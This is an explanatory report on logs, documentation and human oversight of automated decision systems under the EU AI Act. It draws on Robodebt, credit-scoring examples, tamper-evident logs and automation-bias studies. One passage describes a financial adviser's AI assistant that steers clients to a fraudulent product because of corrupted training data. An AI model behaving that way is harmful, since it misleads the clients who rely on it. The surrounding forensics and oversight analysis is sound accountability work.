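| 2015 | In a pilot, only about 40% of people made contact, which implied that 60% of cases would end in a probably inaccurate debt | The department went ahead without a proper evaluation |
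| December 2016 to January 2017 | Staff, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service reported wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and criticised those who complained |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | Officials misled the Ombudsman, who then reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had cancelled debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them | The department corrected individual cases but kept using averaging, and the decisions stayed unpublished |
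| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that the law didn't permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped relying solely on averaging |

The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, and didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

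The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* gives slightly different figures, with an estimated A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts raised against about 433,000 people. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The refunds and write-offs exclude the cost of running the scheme, settling a class action in 2020, and holding the inquiries. The Royal Commission also knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

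All four effects were present. The volume of cases rose about fiftyfold. One false assumption, that people earn the same amount every fortnight, produced errors for many people with irregular work. Recipients couldn't take their claim to another social security system. The delay was the least typical of the four, because the department had figures on how many debts relied on averaging long before it stopped the practice. If the pilot's 60% rate of probably inaccurate debts had held at 20,000 letters a week, each further week would have added 12,000 such debts.

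The individual errors were also large, and many people received demands for thousands of dollars. Scale spread an already serious mistake, which officers had previously been able to catch, to hundreds of thousands of people. Having a single rule did have one advantage, which was that when the government finally gave it up, it could stop the practice everywhere and trace the people it owed money to.

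### Which duties address each effect

An error becomes systemic when many decisions rest on the same faulty model, data or rule, the organisation is slow to find or correct the error, and the people affected can't get a different decision elsewhere. The volume of decisions determines how many people the error harms. Logs, documentation and human oversight address these conditions to different degrees.

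| Condition | Most relevant duty | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Technical documentation, which states the expected error rate | Knowing the rate doesn't reduce it |
| Long delay | Event logs together with human oversight | Someone has to read the logs and be able to stop the system |
| A shared cause | Technical documentation of the data, components and assumptions | Each provider documents only its own system |
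| No alternative | Human oversight by someone with information that the system lacks | One deployer's overseer can't change another's decision |

People can't carefully check every decision at this scale. At five minutes each, 10,000 decisions a day would take more than 800 hours, the work of about 100 full-time employees. Overseers are more useful for watching error patterns, stopping the system, and reconsidering the cases of people who object. Their review gives an applicant a second opinion only if they consider information the model didn't use, rather than just rereading its score.

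Documentation is the safeguard best suited to errors that share a cause. A plain statement that Robodebt assumed equal earnings in every fortnight would have let a benefits lawyer spot the flaw in minutes, which may be why the Cabinet proposal left it out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments document the basis for the assumptions behind such measures, and that agencies using automated decisions make their rules available to independent experts. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the basis for their assumptions, but not to make their rules available to independent experts.

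The provisions on logs, documentation and human oversight don't deal well with repeated exclusion. The AI Act regulates each system separately and doesn't require banks or employers to use different ones. A market surveillance authority could compare several vendors' documentation and discover that they all rely on the same training data, but these provisions don't require it to make that comparison.

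The duties also do little to stop an organisation that knows about a fault and carries on. Before Robodebt began, the department already had the kind of warnings that would oblige a deployer to suspend a system under Article 26, but it took two court cases to make the government change its position.

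## Can logs and documents show what happened?

Robodebt used a rule so simple that anyone who knew it could recompute a debt by hand. Machine-learning decisions are harder to reconstruct. If the woman in the loan example complained about being refused, an investigator would need to find out which version of the model scored her, what data it received, what score it gave, which cut-off the bank applied, what the credit officer saw, and what the bank then did.

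A careful provider might design the event log to produce an entry like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Time of score | 3 March 2028, 14:05:52 |
| Model version | 4.2.1 |
| Input data | Monthly income €2,350; monthly debt payments €610; seven months in current job; one missed payment in two years |
| Source of data | Application form; credit bureau file dated 20 January |
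| Score | 592 |
| Cut-off | 600, under lending policy 17 |
| Shown to reviewer | Score, cut-off and the reason "short time in job" |
| Reviewer | Officer 31; opened the case at 14:06:10 and closed it at 14:06:31 |
| Action | Refusal confirmed; letter sent |
| Hash of previous entry | A string of 64 characters, explained below |

The investigator can see from this entry that the applicant missed the cut-off by eight points, that the credit bureau file was six weeks old, and that the officer confirmed the refusal after 21 seconds without seeing her income or debts. The AI Act doesn't require credit scoring logs to include any of these fields.

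For other questions, the investigator needs the technical documentation, which should explain why a short time in a job lowers the score, how often the model is wrong about people near the cut-off, and whether its training data included many people like this applicant. The investigator can match the two records by model version. If the provider's file describes version 4.1 and the log shows 4.2.1, the file may describe a different model from the one that scored the applicant.

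Neither record shows whether the credit bureau's data was correct or whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was reasonable. In one of its examples, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The score alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged the payment or the bank set the wrong threshold for payments of that type. The log also needs the threshold, the rules the system applied, and the circumstances that justified them.

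### How a hash chain reveals changes

The bank controls its own log, so the investigator has reason to check whether anyone has edited it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a hash.

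In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the applicant's score, and keep the last three digits. The chain below starts from 300. The second applicant scored 612, which is above the cut-off, but the bank refused her by mistake. An employee later changed her score to 592 to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash after the change |
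|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655 | 755 | 755 |
| 2 | 612, changed to 592 | 897 | 877 |
| 3 | 570 | 849 | 709 |

The employee then has a problem:

1. Entry 2 now has the hash 877, but entry 3 still contains 897. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.
2. If the employee corrects the 897 in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes from 849 to 709, which no longer matches the copy in entry 4.
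3. An employee with enough access can recompute every later entry as well. The whole chain is then consistent, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone.
4. If the bank had already sent the hash 849 to someone outside the firm, that person can see that the third entry now gives 709, so someone must have altered the log.

The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing the third score to 710 would restore the hash of 849. SHA-256 prevents this, but the outside copy is still necessary. A regulator, an auditor or a timestamping service could hold it without learning anything about the applicants. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the bank sent it. If the bank sends its latest hash every midnight, someone could change the day's entries undetected until then.

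### Proving one entry among a million

Hash chains are inconvenient for checking a single decision, because the investigator has to recompute every step from that entry to the hash held by the outside party. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The log software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The bank sends the root to the outside party.

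With four entries, A to D, someone who wants to check C needs only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. They hash C, combine that hash with D's, combine the result with the hash for A and B, and compare the final hash with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, just over a million, needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The bank could prove that the applicant's entry was in the log without revealing anyone else's.

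Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by choosing and taking a series of actions. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The software handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a lender needs for 10,000 decisions a day but less than a third of the rate at which Knight Capital's router was trading. The technique is well established. Certificate Transparency already uses it in public logs of billions of the certificates that identify websites.

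Zhang's system protects the log from the agents whose actions it records, but not from someone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the whole tree. The bank has that control over its own log, which is why the outside copy matters. A dishonest firm could also show one log to its regulator and another to its auditor, and they would discover the difference only if they compared roots.

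Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention tamper evidence. But *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among its checks for human oversight, so an assessor who used that list would ask about them.

### Missing and false entries

Hashes can't prove that the log was complete. If someone removes an entry, the numbering will show a gap, but a decision that the system never recorded leaves no gap. To find unrecorded decisions, the investigator has to compare the log with an independent record. If the bank sent 10,000 refusal letters in a month and the log contains 9,940 refusals, 60 decisions are missing. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a similar comparison between orders entering and leaving its router.

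Hashes also can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Solozobov describes a payment that gets a fraud score of 0.62 because the data is out of date, so nobody reviews it. With current data, it would have scored 0.85. The log correctly records what the system received, but in the archive the payment looks exactly like a harmless one until somebody reports the fraud or checks the data against its source.

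In fraud detection, the errors that leave no trace are mostly wrong approvals, because a customer whose payment the bank blocks will usually complain. In lending, they are mostly wrongful refusals, because a bad loan eventually shows up as a missed payment.

### From a record to a legal finding

Even a complete and accurate log may not settle a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish a finding of fact only if it contains two things. One is a label that places the event in the right legal category, and the other is the relation between events that the finding depends on. Janssen gives four findings that a basic log can't support, if it shows only what the system did, when, and whether it had permission:

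| Finding | What the basic log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Protected data left the organisation | Whether the data was protected, and whether the channel led outside |
| A person could have intervened | Who had the authority to, and how much time they had |
| An information barrier held | Whether a message drew on a confidential file |
| An agent's authority was valid | Whether anyone had limited or withdrawn it by then |

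To illustrate the third finding, Janssen imagines a firm with two AI agents. One reads confidential files about a planned deal, and the other sends messages to the trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and both appear in the log. The firm has broken the law only if information from the files reached the traders, and the log doesn't show whether it did.

The second finding matters for the loan because the sample entry shows that the officer confirmed the refusal, but not that she could have approved the loan. The provider could fix this by recording her lending limit and whether the override button was active. Without those details, the log might satisfy Article 12 but provide no evidence of the oversight that Article 14 requires. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires the extra labels.

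The argument is nearly true by definition, since investigators can't learn from a record what it leaves out. But they also have other evidence. They could learn the officer's lending limit from her job description, or by asking her. Whether basic logs are inadequate in practice must therefore be tested, and Janssen has designed an experiment to do so. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one with a basic log, one with a log that also traces where information came from, and one with the full set of labels and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not yet published results.

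Janssen leaves discrimination out of the theory because discrimination depends on a pattern across many decisions. This is a large omission for credit scoring. An investigator who suspects that the model gives lower scores to one ethnic group needs thousands of log entries and a way to know each applicant's ethnicity, which a bank's log probably won't contain.

### Decisions made by several agents

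Decisions are harder to reconstruct when several AI agents contribute to them. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with four agents: one collects the applicant's documents, another retrieves her credit history, a third summarises it, and a fourth decides. The log could list every step and still not show which step caused the refusal.

Solozobov rated four types of system on six kinds of evidence, such as the logic of the decision, its thresholds and any human override. Systems with fixed rules produce five of the six without extra work. Systems that combine a model with rules, like a credit score with a cut-off, produce three, and a model with a human reviewer produces one. Groups of agents produce none, because the decision, the evidence and the responsibility are divided among them. These are one person's ratings, and they measure what a system records by default, so better logging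 could improve them. A high rating doesn't mean a system is sound, since Robodebt would have scored well.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a simulated chain of four steps to show how the obvious test for finding a cause can go wrong. The test is to change one step, run the rest again, and see whether the outcome changes. In the simulation, step 2 retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Step 4 acts on that value, copying it 90% of the time and reversing it otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 do nothing. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4. In the run that Mahale examines, both values are 1, so the outcome is 1.

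The table shows how much the outcome changes on average when an investigator redoes one step. This average depends on whether the later steps make new random choices or repeat their original ones.

| Step redone | Real role | New random choices | Original random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves the information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the information | −0.05 | −0.05 |

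If an investigator reruns the steps with new random choices, step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, because redoing step 1 also reruns step 2, which may then retrieve something else. Reusing the original random choices correctly shows that the irrelevant steps have no effect. But the investigator can do this only if the log recorded those choices during the original run, since nobody can add them afterwards.

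Even that isn't always enough. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses the information step 2 retrieved. The average of the two steps is then 0.5 whatever step 2 retrieved, so step 2 seems to have had no effect. An investigator who measures an effect of zero therefore can't conclude that the step was harmless.

Investigators can also disagree about what counts as the cause. Mahale compared two methods of identifying it, one that picks the step whose own action made the most difference and one, taken from earlier research, that picks the step at which the outcome became inevitable. The methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are defensible, so a provider that names a cause has to explain which definition of cause it is using.

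Real language models are harder to replay exactly than the simulation. Mahale cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batching changes with how busy the servers are. An exact replay therefore also requires a record of the software and hardware.

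Mahale proposes twelve requirements for logs of agentic systems. Among other things, the log should contain each step's inputs and outputs, the source of its random choices, and the state of any outside data when the system read it. If several companies run different parts of the system, they should use a common identifier so that someone can reconstruct the record. About half of the requirements add only small amounts of data. The most demanding is to store the probabilities from which a model chose its words. No provider has tried to meet all twelve. Mahale also planned an experiment to test whether ordinary logs show which steps caused a decision, but had no access to a live regulated system to run it on.

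### What investigators can reach

What an investigator can conclude depends heavily on access, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, explain. They imagine a financial adviser's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties who investigate it:

- The provider has the model and its training data. It traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples, with high confidence.
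- The advisory firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the assistant consulted. It can rule out some explanations, with medium confidence.
- An outside regulator has only the assistant's answers. It can show a harmful pattern but not the cause, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model.

Some evidence also disappears faster than the rest. A model's working memory may last for less than one request. The full text the model received, including any documents it looked up, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone saves it. Logs last as long as the firm keeps them, and the model and its training data last longest. The people who first notice the harm usually can't get access to these, because the provider holds them.

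Dehghantanha and Homayoun are probably too pessimistic about regulators, at least in the EU. Once the AI Act's rules apply, an authority can demand the documentation, the training data and any logs under the provider's control. The refused applicant has only a letter from the bank, and so is in a much weaker position.

The paper is more persuasive about "model version attestation", a verifiable link between a particular output and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. The "4.2.1" in the sample log entry is only a label, and a provider could change the model without changing the label. If the entry also contained a hash of the model file, the investigator could check that the file the provider handed over matched the one recorded in the log. This check would still depend on the log accurately recording which file was running. The paper presents its methods as a first attempt,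 and nobody has yet tested them on a collection of real cases.

### The unfinished logging standards

Two standards are meant to specify what a log should contain. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and adapts it to the AI Act. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal.

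Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, after voting closed in February on the previous draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). DIN, the German standards body, already lists ISO/IEC 24970 with the year 2026 on its *Artificial intelligence* project page.

The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. In October 2025, CEN, one of the EU's official standards organisations, and CENELEC, its electrical counterpart, had adopted special measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). On the new schedule, providers would have about six months between the publication of the logging standard and the date the rules start to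 apply to credit scoring. The EU cited its first AI Act standard in October 2026, but that one covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, the international draft calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries should include error codes, their severity, the system's attempts to recover, times, and user identities where privacy allows. The draft doesn't require a fixed format. These fields suit technical faults, but a wrongful refusal usually produces no error code, because the software has worked as designed.

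The European draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A bank could meet that definition and still be unable to explain why its system refused a particular applicant. But the draft also requires providers to choose which events to record by analysing how their system could cause harm, so a provider that treated wrongful refusals as a serious harm would have to log more.

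Mahale argues that the EU never clearly decided what belongs in a log. The Act leaves the details to standards, and the Commission's request for the logging standard only requires the drafters to cover everything in Article 12. The criticism of the request is fair, but the drafters were free to go further than the request did, and Mahale wrote without access to their draft.

### Six months of logs

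The Act's six-month minimum for logs is long enough for some harms and much too short for others:

| Harm | Time to surface | What a six-month log would still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's duplicate orders | Minutes | Everything |
| A refused applicant who complains promptly | Weeks | Her entry |
| Loans that the bank should have refused | Often a year or more | Probably nothing |
| Robodebt's averaging | Three years from the first mass letters to the end of the practice | Only the last six months |

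If Robodebt's records had been kept for only six months, an investigator who started in November 2019 would have found nothing from before May 2019. Recipients who had kept their payslips for only six months, as the department advised, had the same problem.

US lending law is more generous, but lenders may still discard records before an applicant's time to sue runs out. They generally have to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, while an applicant can sue for discrimination up to five years after it happened.

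CEN's draft European standard could lengthen the retention period. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. People could disagree about whether a refused loan counts as irreversible harm, and the wording may change before publication. Mahale suggests the simpler rule of keeping logs for as long as the technical documentation, or ten years.

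Storage is no obstacle to logging a credit model's decisions. The sample entry would take up less than a kilobyte, so a lender that made 10,000 decisions a day would produce under 4 gigabytes of logs a year. Ten years of logs would fit on a cheap memory stick. Agentic systems could need far more space, especially if providers stored the probabilities behind every word.

The Act's start dates create another gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Mahale points out that this right kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, while the duty to keep logs moved to December 2027. For 16 months, a bank might owe an applicant an explanation without having had to keep the logs behind it. But the right, like the duties in Articles 72 and 73, probably doesn't cover any systems yet.

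### The conflict with privacy

The best reason to delete logs is that they contain personal data. The sample entry reveals the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and ten years of such entries would be valuable to a thief. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. A legal duty to keep logs for six months justifies keeping them for that long, but after that the bank needs another reason, such as defending itself against possible claims. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise deleting everything as soon as the six months are over.

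Tamper evidence seems to make this worse, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. To avoid this, the bank can store the personal data separately, add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and put only the hash in the chain. The bank can later delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain. Without the random number, someone could guess the data by hashing every plausible combination of income and debts until one matched.

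Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Leaving ethnicity out of a log protects applicants if the log leaks, but then nobody can use the log alone to check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

Users have little control over logs once a court wants them, as a dispute over ChatGPT shows. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered most consumer accounts, including those of people who had deleted their conversations and had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

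OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The publishers also had a reasonable argument. Without the order, the company they were suing would, within a month, have deleted evidence that might have supported their case. A refused loan applicant has the same interest in stopping her bank from deleting its logs. But her own entry would be enough for an individual complaint, so a court could order the bank to keep just that entry. A discrimination claim would need many more people's entries.

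### How good is the documentation?

Technical documentation has fewer privacy problems, and the ten-year retention period makes it more likely to survive, but its quality is a weakness. Much of what Annex IV of the AI Act requires comes from two voluntary formats from the late 2010s. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" itself. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which give a model's intended uses, its limits and its accuracy for different groups of people.

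Developers adopted model cards widely but filled them in unevenly. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An investigator looking into a wrongful refusal would mostly want the limitations and evaluation sections.

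Large AI companies have become less open as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. Part of the fall is due to changes in the 2025 edition, which added new companies and changed some of the questions. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Both studies cover public documents. Providers may write fuller files for a regulator that can fine them, but nobody will know until authorities start asking for those files.

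A complete document can also be wrong. Mahale cites his own earlier study of attempts to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. When he varied the method in ways experts would accept, 73.2% of pairs of analyses reached opposite conclusions about the same claim. A provider could therefore honestly file an explanation that another competent analyst would contradict.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to catch. One number in a table in Mahale's paper on agents was wrong because he had copied it from the row above. Nobody noticed the error in two critical reviews and four readings, until a program compared every number in the table with the original results. Regulators could check AI documentation the same way if they asked providers for the underlying test results along with the signed report.

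## Do human overseers catch the errors?

A log can show that the credit officer confirmed a refusal after 21 seconds, but not whether she would have noticed a wrong score. That depends on her job, how much time she has, and how people behave when a machine has already given an answer.

Organisations usually arrange human oversight in one of three ways. The table shows what each would involve for a lender that makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, if staff spend two minutes on each case and work eight hours without a break.

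| Arrangement | What people do | Staff needed | When they can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirm or overturn every decision | About 42 | Before the applicant hears |
| Monitoring | Watch error rates and alerts, and stop the system if necessary | A few | Once the fault shows up in the figures |
| Sampling | Re-examine 200 of the day's decisions afterwards | One | Days or weeks later |

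Eight reviewers could approve all 10,000 decisions if each worked as fast as the officer in the sample log entry, which would tempt a lender that wants to cut costs.

Checking a sample of decisions is more useful for measuring errors than for correcting them. If a model makes 10,000 decisions a day and 100 are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain two of the mistakes on average. A new fault that made one decision in 20 wrong would appear about ten times in the first day's sample, but one that affected ten applicants a day would have only an 18% chance of appearing. Monitoring detects a fault only if it changes a figure that somebody is watching. If a model has always underrated self-employed people, for example, its error rate won't change.

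A lender can't tell from an AI system's accuracy alone how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the model gets 100 of its 10,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers catch half of those but overturn 1% of the correct decisions. They leave 50 of the original errors and add 99 new ones, so the lender has 149 errors instead of 100.

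In general, if *N* decisions include *E* errors, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct decisions, the number of errors left is:

*E*(1 − *d*) + (*N* − *E*)*f*

The table keeps the same reviewers and changes the model.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 2% | 200 | 198 |
| 5% | 500 | 345 |
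| 10% | 1,000 | 590 |

These reviewers are worth having only if the model is wrong at least about 2% of the time. A more accurate model needs more accurate reviewers, so with the 1% model they would have to keep their false overrides below about 0.5% to do any good.

The lender can improve the result by choosing which decisions people review. Suppose all 100 errors are wrongful refusals, among 3,000 refusals in total. If reviewers look only at refusals, they correct 50 errors and wrongly approve 29 people, which leaves 79 errors. They also can't create new wrongful refusals. The 29 mistaken loans may still cost the lender money and leave borrowers with debts they can't repay. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, treats the risks that human intervention introduces as ones that good oversight should reduce.

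### Mistakes in plain sight

The 50% detection rate is an assumption, but experiments suggest that it isn't absurdly low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right mark by counting. Some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and others saw one, worth 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, but they told a random half of the teachers that it came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI grader.

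Each teacher then gave their own mark. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who attributed it to a colleague were off from the right mark by 1.39 points on average, and those who attributed it to AI were off by 1.59. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

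The label made fairly little difference compared with the errors that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Even with the answers already checked for them, teachers corrected only about half of that error when the mark was too harsh, and less when it was too lenient. This is a bad sign for credit officers, since a wrongful loan refusal is also a harsh mistake, but marking one exercise in an online survey is very different from lending.

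Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give a bank little reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be the best overseers.

Wrong advice can reduce accuracy much more when the task is harder. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

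The review doesn't calculate an average effect across its studies, which don't all agree. Three of them, including two on decisions by public officials, found no general tendency to follow the machine. People followed advice that matched what they already believed. In a Dutch experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants were more willing to act on a low score by ending a teacher's contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. An overseer with this bias would let through the errors that anti-discrimination law is meant to stop.

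### Bias that no single case reveals

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools claimed that they rejected no applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The article reports on a study of whether such review removes racial bias.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The AI recommendations were simulated, and the milder biases were copied from three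 real language models.

For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Mild bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Mild bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the mild biases almost exactly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor could be swayed by them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices about 13% away from stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

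These participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with some hiring experience did no better. They also had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations, because the candidates were equally good and following the AI was defensible every time. The discrimination was visible only across many decisions, so even a careful reviewer who approves applications one at a time would struggle to see it. A colleague who compared selection rates by group at the end of the week would find it quickly, provided the employer recorded the groups.

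### When the system knows more than the reviewer

Oversight is harder still when reviewers couldn't have produced the answer themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 British freelancers to judge a 2023 version of GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got research guidance that the model had written about its own answer.

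The model was right 75% of the time, people with the guidance 73% and people without it 74%, so participants' research produced no gain over accepting the model's answer. On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as a sign that it was correct.

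The participants showed some discernment, since they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones. The guidance was also mediocre. On questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a layperson find the truth. Current models are much more capable, so deferring to them is right more often and reviewers get less practice at spotting mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which helps explain when human review works. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either.

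Trusting an AI too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They did improve when they received contextual information about the patient. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. This suggests that the bank should send the officer the applications where she can find information the model lacks, such as a record of rent payments.

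An overseer who reviews only some applications may lose the ability to judge them if the model handles all the others. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers lose this skill because the system now does the work that kept it fresh. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any overseer's skill over time, but the practice it recommends is easy to adopt.

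### What makes overseers better

Several measures in Romeo and Conti's review did reduce automation bias, mostly by making people think for themselves before they accepted an answer.

Buçinca and colleagues made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. All three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants preferred the systems with explanations, so a bank that chooses software based on what its staff like may choose the wrong one. In a medical study by Cabitza and colleagues, however, doctors who decided first were less accurate overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and some clung to their own mistakes, though they were less easily misled when the AI was wrong.

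Extra time also helps, but probably only people who know what to look for. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time for their final decision relied more on the AI, and that looking at the case for longer beforehand made them trust their own judgement. But the freelancers had 20 minutes a question and gained nothing. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to accept false advice.

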